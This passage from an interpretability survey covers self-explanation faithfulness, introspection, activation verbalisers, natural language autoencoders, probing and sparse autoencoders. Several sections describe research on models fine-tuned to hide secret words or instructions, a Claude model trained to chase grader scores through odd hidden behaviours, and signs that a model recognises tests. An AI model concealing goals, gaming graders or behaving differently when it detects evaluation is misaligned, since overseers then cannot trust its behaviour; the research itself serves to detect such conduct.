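Ordinary training does little to make a model describe itself accurately, but developers can reward it for doing so. Cheah and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. They illustrate the method with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Inserting the word "secretly" might change the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The model earns a reward for mentioning the insertion in its explanation if the insertion changed its answer, or for leaving it out if the answer stayed the same.

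They measured success by the correlation, over about 2,000 examples, between an insertion's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it. For Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from near zero to as high as 0.66, and up to 0.69 on question types absent from the training data. A model could have earned every reward by ignoring all insertions and never mentioning them, but then there would have been no correlation to measure.

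Cheah and colleagues also trained the models just to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned this well but still struggled to mention the same insertions when explaining themselves, so identifying an influence and disclosing it in an explanation were separate skills. Training on random words also transferred poorly to another kind of insertion, a user's stated opinion. Only Llama showed any transfer, and only from random words to opinions.

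The reward has to be recalculated throughout training because the model's behaviour keeps changing, so an explanation that was correct at the start may be wrong by the end. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint, and trained the model to state what would happen if the cue were absent. The training labels always described the original model. Training also penalised the model for drifting from its original answers, though some drift still occurred.

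Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model could either repeat its training labels or describe what it now did. It described its current behaviour in 79% of these cases on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty for drifting, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

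Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. So the explanations probably depended on some of the same internal processing as the answers. The researchers think the labels must stay close to the model's current behaviour during training, although their tests of different learning rates gave some evidence against this. The explanations were also very narrow, and a model that can state whether removing a hint would change its answer may still explain its reasons poorly.

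### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Privileged access means having information about oneself that an outside observer lacks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested for it by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better for all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, or about nine-tenths as much. The difference could arise because a model examines its own processing, or just because it has the same habits when explaining as when answering.

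Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, ruled out common-sense guesses by giving models arbitrary preferences. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated tastes. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. Nobody told the model what the tastes were or trained it to report them. Early in training, the model already chose products that fit the intended tastes well, but the tastes it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. With more training on choices alone, the correlation rose to 0.83.

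They then made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The parts that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones (an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08). This is good evidence that the accurate reports came from the same stored preferences as the choices, at least in a setting this simple.

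*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection, requiring both privileged access and a second-order representation, meaning an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Using stored preferences to produce a report does not meet the second condition.

Singh and colleagues also found that some apparent successes did not even establish privileged access. In one earlier experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the embeddings of the input words, before the network had processed them, matched or beat the models. When Singh and colleagues used labels that no longer matched the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

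In another experiment, Lindsey had reported that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers inserted a concept directly into their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook this for tampering with their activations, even after instructions to tell the two apart. They seem to have noticed that something was odd without identifying what. (Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used.)

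Much of the dispute is about what should count as introspection. There is decent evidence that models sometimes have information about themselves that outsiders lack, but little evidence that they monitor their own processing. An explanation can be faithful without such monitoring, as long as whatever produced the answer also shapes the explanation. Some researchers train a separate activation verbaliser to describe a model's activations, so that they don't have to rely on the model's self-knowledge.

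### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are very plausible but doubtfully faithful, and can still help people make decisions. They doubt that current faithfulness tests work on language models. A model may change its answer when the same prompt is repeated or a comma is missing, or keep answering from memory after a researcher removes the relevant words. A change in the answer may therefore have nothing to do with the explanation.

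Randomness explains some of the failures, but not most of them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Gemma-3-27B, such a predictor would achieve a normalised gain of 91%, compared with 35% from the model's explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 78% and 36%.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to assess. A medical model could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check those points against the patient's records, so the list could be useful even if the model reached its own view some other way. This approach also carries a risk, since the researchers cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

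They still want explanations to be faithful, and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that an explanation can be valuable without revealing how the model reached its conclusion. Whether faithfulness matters seems to depend on what the person wants to do. A doctor deciding on a treatment needs sound arguments about the patient, while a typist whom a hiring model rejected for lacking a computer science degree needs the actual reason. Sensible-sounding advice about gaining more office experience would not help the typist.

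## Translating a model's activations into sentences

An activation verbaliser is itself a language model, trained to turn another model's activations into text.

Suppose a language model has read "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" and is about to answer "negative". Its activation at the last word might hold information about the genre, the reviewer's disappointment and the coming answer. A verbaliser might describe it as "a mixed film review that comes out negative". Nobody has the correct description to compare this with, so verbalisers are hard to train and check.

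### Feeding in numbers as if they were words

An activation from a middle layer is a list of numbers the same length as an embedding. Software can therefore put an activation where a word's embedding would go, and the model will process it along with the words around it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write prompts such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds a place for one activation. They let the verbaliser process the prompt for two layers and then add the activation at each placeholder:

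h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is what the verbaliser has computed at the placeholder, v is the activation from the model under study (the target model), and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Only the direction of v affects the result, so the same formula works for activations of very different sizes.

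### Training on questions with known answers

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions about a model's activations. In their data, an instruction tells an assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. They save activations from the conversation and train a verbaliser to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answers from the instruction.

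Karvonen and colleagues call their verbalisers Activation Oracles and train them on two more tasks. In one, the oracle answers yes/no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the other, it receives activations from a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. This second task works with any text because it requires no labels. The full training mixture has about a million examples.

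The main tests use models that conceal information. In the Taboo task, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another task, the target model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle recovered them 59% of the time, against 52%. The tests are demanding because the oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the target model did better than the oracle.

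### Models trained to describe their own computations

Researchers can also get known answers by experimenting on the target model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took a model that was completing "Paris is the capital of", swapped in an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed to "Italy". They also recorded whether removing a hint changed the model's answer to an exam question. They then trained copies of the target model, and a different model, to predict the results. The table shows how often each prediction about Qwen3-8B was entirely correct:

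| Experiment | Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping an activation | 64% | 54% | 5% |
| Removing a hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two columns as privileged access, an idea that also came up in the dispute over whether models can introspect. Another of their results suggests a simpler explanation, that a verbaliser benefits from having activations like the target's, whether or not it is the same model. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, meaning directions in its activations that are active on few inputs. The older Llama-3-8B did as well as the target's own copy (77 and 76 out of 100), while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. Its score rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

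### Natural language autoencoders

Both approaches can only train on questions that someone already knows how to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method without this restriction. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an input into a code and one that rebuilds the input from the code. In this method, the code is English text. The first network, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and the second, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

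Each round of training goes like this:

1. Run the target model on some text and save an activation h.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description z into an activation, AR(z).
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − AR(z)‖², and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that led to small errors.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

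FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would get 0.

Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable, and in some early runs it degenerated into garbled strings even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training the verbaliser and the reconstructor on these summaries gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, with a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to the summaries' style, raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.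 Because of the warm start, the verbaliser learns to write from one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions about Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model would probably do well on all of these tests just by reading the input, so they use the tests only to compare autoencoders with each other.

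An auditing game gives better evidence that these translations are useful. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it expected an automated grader to score highly, which led to dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI agents then had to find the common cause without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

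The method also helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Explanations of activations from well before the reply repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

### Accurate reconstruction from a false description

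Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can be false even if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Take the description "This is a mixed film review, and the model is giving the plot more weight than the acting." The first half may be enough to identify the activation, so the second half, which describes what the activation does, could be false without making the reconstruction worse. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, the verbaliser is rewarded for bringing it closer to the original activation, which a false statement can also do.

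When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one, which is encouraging. But losing a false claim related to the topic also hurt more than losing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and that true claims do well because they are usually close. Both trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input text. Nobody has run the same test on claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against the text.

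A separate worry is that the two networks communicate through a hidden code in the explanations, but so far this looks unfounded. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts or translating them into French reduced the FVE only a little. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, though the explanations can still be false.

### How much of the text is made up

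In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation, meaning invented detail, in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each explanation into single claims and had a language model check these against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. However, another model given only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

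An explanation of a model's activations can get details wrong and still be informative. In one example, the source text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader still learns that the passage is about somebody's real name and gets a rough idea of how it is spelled.

The confabulation rate probably overstates how often the explanations are wrong about the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read only the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation mentioned a rabbit. A check against the text would count this as unsupported, because no rabbit had appeared yet. But the model went on to end the next line with "rabbit", so the mention was the most useful part of the explanation. The invented names for Jonn Hart can't be explained this way.

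More training doesn't solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the fraction of variance explained (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

Lek and colleagues also found that the objective doesn't always reward informative explanations. Suppose an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. If the reconstructor guesses east, the squared error is 0 for east, 4 for west, and 2 for north or south, which averages 2. If the explanation rules out north and south, the error for guessing east is 0 or 4, which still averages 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

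An alternative method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between north and east, an explanation that rules out north is useful. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 78% with the standard method to 61% with Flow-NLA on Gemma-3-12B, from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 81% to 73% on Apertus-v1.5-8B. The explanations remained about as useful for predictions, but most of their claims still had no support in the text.

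A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model judge the checkable claims during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

### Whether the prompt already contained the answer

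An explanation can be true and still reveal nothing about the model. Activations hold a lot of information about the input, so a verbaliser might recover the text, which researchers call text inversion, and then answer from it as any reader could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that a language model given only the input text matched or outperformed verbalisers on a common set of test questions. Good results on those questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads anything from the activations beyond the prompt.

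Secret words make a better test because they never appear in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers to 12 fine-tuned models without retraining them. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In a similar test, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as a person's favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the name. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

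Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalisers activations that no text had produced. For example, they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". On about 30,000 analogies of this kind, the explanations named the expected word (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The verbaliser can't have been recovering a prompt, because no prompt matched these activations.

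Verbalisers do read activations, but a stronger model might get the same information from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. It almost always did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text, so the activations held information that the model couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The explanations are therefore more useful for learning what Qwen3-8B has picked up than for learning about the blogger, which is easier with a better model.

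The results are weakest on what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite Karvonen and others, who found that several activation-based methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may not contain much information about what would have happened otherwise. That would be a serious limit, because people who ask why a model gave an answer often want to know what would have changed it.

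### Telling good answers from guesses

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little information. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ways of measuring an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language*, using 20 words, four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method. They either asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, sampled 20 answers and counted how many agreed, or gave it the 20 words and compared their probabilities.

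The last three columns show how often a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than tossing a coin:

| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, from list | Stated number | Agreement | List probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
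| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The stated number was useless because the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. The list helped because most wrong answers given without it were generic words, such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the correct word. But a person looking for an unknown secret has no list, so agreement between repeated answers is then the best of these options.

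Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on this task in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. A single answer was right 47% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy to 94%, but left just a fifth of the cases.

Bauer and colleagues also tried to improve the oracles. They thought the LatentQA data encouraged vague answers and guesses, because activations often don't contain the details it asks about. They replaced it with questions written by a language model, which splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first. They also used activations from five neighbouring layers and injected them more strongly. On AObench, their new set of tests, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They describe the improved oracles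 as marginally more capable but substantially more usable, since the answers were more specific and contained fewer made-up claims. The oracles still make things up often, and in many settings reading the target model's written reasoning is just as informative.

### Checks a user can run

The easiest check is to compare the explanation with the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were right about broad themes more often than about names or quotations, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Another useful check is to give a capable model only the text and ask it the same question. If it gives the same answer, the explanation isn't evidence of anything specific to the activations.

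Claims about what the model is doing need an experiment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation from the couplet, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations, and added it to the target model's activation at the end of the first line. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and about half of the attempts succeeded in changing the rhyme as intended. (Replacing the activation outright had no effect on this model.)

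This could have worked just by making "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, small changes to the prompt could alter this behaviour.

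Šekrst and Geld propose routinely testing each part of an explanation that describes what an activation does. The user edits that part and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does, the user can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the claim is true.

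An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. The explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a coding benchmark as a test on 26% of its problems, and real conversations as tests less than 1% of the time. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower these rates, and pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised them. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real conversations. But that something could be a belief about being tested or just a response to artificial-sounding prompts, and either would have passed these checks. Telling them apart would require prompts that sound artificial but clearly come from real users.

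## Concepts and grammatical properties

Activation verbalisers can write anything about a model's activations, and many of their claims are false. Claims are easier to check when researchers pick one property in advance, such as gender, sentiment or part of speech, and test whether the model represents it and whether it affects the output. This work covers two of the survey's forms, concepts and linguistic information.

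### Concept activation vectors

Kim's team tested concepts on image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their method TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", it goes like this:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and save the activations from one layer.
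3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly along v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative,

S = ∇g(a) · v

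where a is the picture's activations and g is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score.

TCAV can be applied to the invented review classifier by treating h, b and u as its only activations. The concept is "contrast", and its examples are texts containing "but". If the other words are equally common in both sets, v points along b. The score for the negative class is −s, which changes with b at the rate 2u. Of the eight possible inputs, five get a negative prediction, and three of those contain "unfulfilling", so the TCAV score is 60%. This shows that contrast makes some reviews more negative, but not that "unfulfilling" determines which ones. TCAV also uses only the sign of the derivative, so a tiny effect counts as much as a decisive one.

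Any set of pictures, even a random set, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 50%. This test eliminated a result suggesting that dots mattered to the model's classification of zebras.

They also tested TCAV on a task where they could check its answers. They trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varying how reliable the captions were from network to network, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty crowd workers were shown highlighted pixels for two of the networks and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

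TCAV showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in widely used image classifiers, but someone had to think of testing for that concept. Likewise, TCAV would not have revealed the hiring model's odd requirement for typists unless someone had collected examples of computer science degrees.

### Tracing gender through a language model

A derivative only describes very small changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, make full-sized changes and measure which parts of the model transmit them. Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that":

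| Prompt | Next word "he" | Next word "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

Vig and colleagues then separate one component's contribution from that of the rest of the model. To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the prompt but give the component the value it would have had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they change the prompt to "man" but hold the component at its "nurse" value. A large indirect effect means that information about gender reaches the output through that component.

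The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the units that compute attention weights. Vig and colleagues found that changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144 on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". On prompts about professions, the average total effect was 0.12 for a GPT-2 with random weights and 112 for the trained model, so the effect came from training.

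However, part of the total effect comes from the meaning of "he", which refers to men, and not from stereotyping. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 for the first prompt, but its total effect would still be 12.1 if "man" gave the same ratio as before.

A small indirect effect is also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that networks often have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Changing one pathway may then have no effect, even though the same change would matter if the others were absent.

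### Probing for grammar

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To look for parts of speech, researchers save the activation for each word in a labelled text and train the probe to output "noun", "verb" and so on, without changing the language model. Step 3 of TCAV also trains a probe, but TCAV then checks whether the model's output is sensitive to what the probe found. Most work on grammar skipped this check and treated high probe accuracy as evidence that the model had learned grammar.

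A probe can reach high accuracy even when most of the network's layers are random. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, an early language model, and a copy with random weights in every layer above the embeddings. The probe identified the correct part of speech 97.8% of the time for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, compared with 91.3% from the embeddings alone. Even a random network mixes information from neighbouring words into each activation, and the probe can learn to use that information.

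*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scanning study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. Under the standard statistical methods of the time, regions of the fish's brain appeared to respond to social emotions. The paper demonstrates a similar effect with a simple sentiment probe, which did better than it should have on a BERT model with entirely random weights. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and reporting only what the trained network adds.

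Random labels cause trouble too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred. "Walk" might always be an adjective, for example. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they call the gap between accuracy on real and random labels selectivity:

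| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real labels, but it was far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

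Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and subtracting it may remove part of what the researcher wanted to measure. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

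### Measuring how hard the probe has to work

Voita and Titov suggest measuring how much effort it takes for a probe to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a text, but only Alice has the part-of-speech labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99.

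At first they have no probe to share. Alice sends a small first block of labels without one, they both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to send the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total, called the description length, is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the activations make the property easy to read, the probe learns it from few examples and most blocks cost little. If the probe has to memorise words one by one, every new word is expensive.

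| Layer of ELMo | Labels | Accuracy | Description length (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | real | 93.7% | 173 |
| Embeddings | random | 96.3% | 302 |
| First layer | real | 97.5% | 96 |
| First layer | random | 91.9% | 515 |

On the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real ones, while description length ranked them correctly. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy ranked the labels incorrectly for eight of them, and description length for none. Description length also separated the trained ELMo from the random one more clearly than accuracy did, with 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one on a larger collection of text. Sun still used this kind of probe in 2026.

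A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use. Suppose the invented classifier receives the embeddings of "suspense" and "drama" along with the rest of the review. A probe could then identify the film's genre perfectly, with a very short description length, although genre has no effect on the score. To establish that the model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. Vig and colleagues do this for gender, and they cite work in which Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from a model's activations and measured the effect on its predictions.

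### Testing behaviour instead

Researchers can also test how a model handles grammar without looking at its activations. The survey's main example is HANS, a dataset by McCoy and colleagues for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that these models just checked whether the second sentence reused words from the first. For example, "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", although all its words appear there.

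The HANS dataset contains sentence pairs on which three shortcuts give the wrong answer. BERT, which got 83% on ordinary test data, was right on only 17% of pairs where the second sentence reused words from the first in any order. It got 5% when the second sentence was an unbroken stretch of the first, and 17% when it was a complete grammatical unit within the first. People averaged 77% on HANS, though Madsen and colleagues note that the figures aren't directly comparable.

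Faithfulness is hardly an issue for these scores, since they only record the model's answers. Splitting them by shortcut makes them explanatory, because one overall score would show that BERT fails but not where. The shortcuts are still an interpretation, and something else might produce the same errors. HANS also can't show what BERT represents. BERT's activations may contain who paid whom even if its answers don't reflect it, and a probe would then find that information.

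### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes and TCAV need a concept to look for, while sparse autoencoders find candidates without one. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents many more properties than it has numbers in an activation, by giving each property its own direction and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard method. An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths zⱼ, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds x by adding up directions dⱼ in those strengths:

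x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts both parts to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ| small, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the penalty on using many features. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild x exactly from the first two with strengths 3 and 4, or from the last alone with strength 5. The penalties are 7λ and 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 73,728 features, 80 to 320 of them active at a time.

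The features come without names. In the usual procedure, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label, and a second model uses the label to predict whether the feature will be active on new texts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test five times on a published autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B and got an average score of 0.839, with very little variation between runs. Other methods describe a feature by the output words it promotes, or write rules over several features.

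That sounds good, but features that are partly random get similar scores. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which they fixed either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well names predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
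| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The partly random versions still learned something, so the result doesn't prove that trained features are meaningless. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of up to 0.6 in a direction learned in training. Still, the result means that a good naming score is poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's own variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features even in language models with random weights.

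Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while a close relative called BatchTopK found only three. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features, though the extent of the failure depends a lot on the design.

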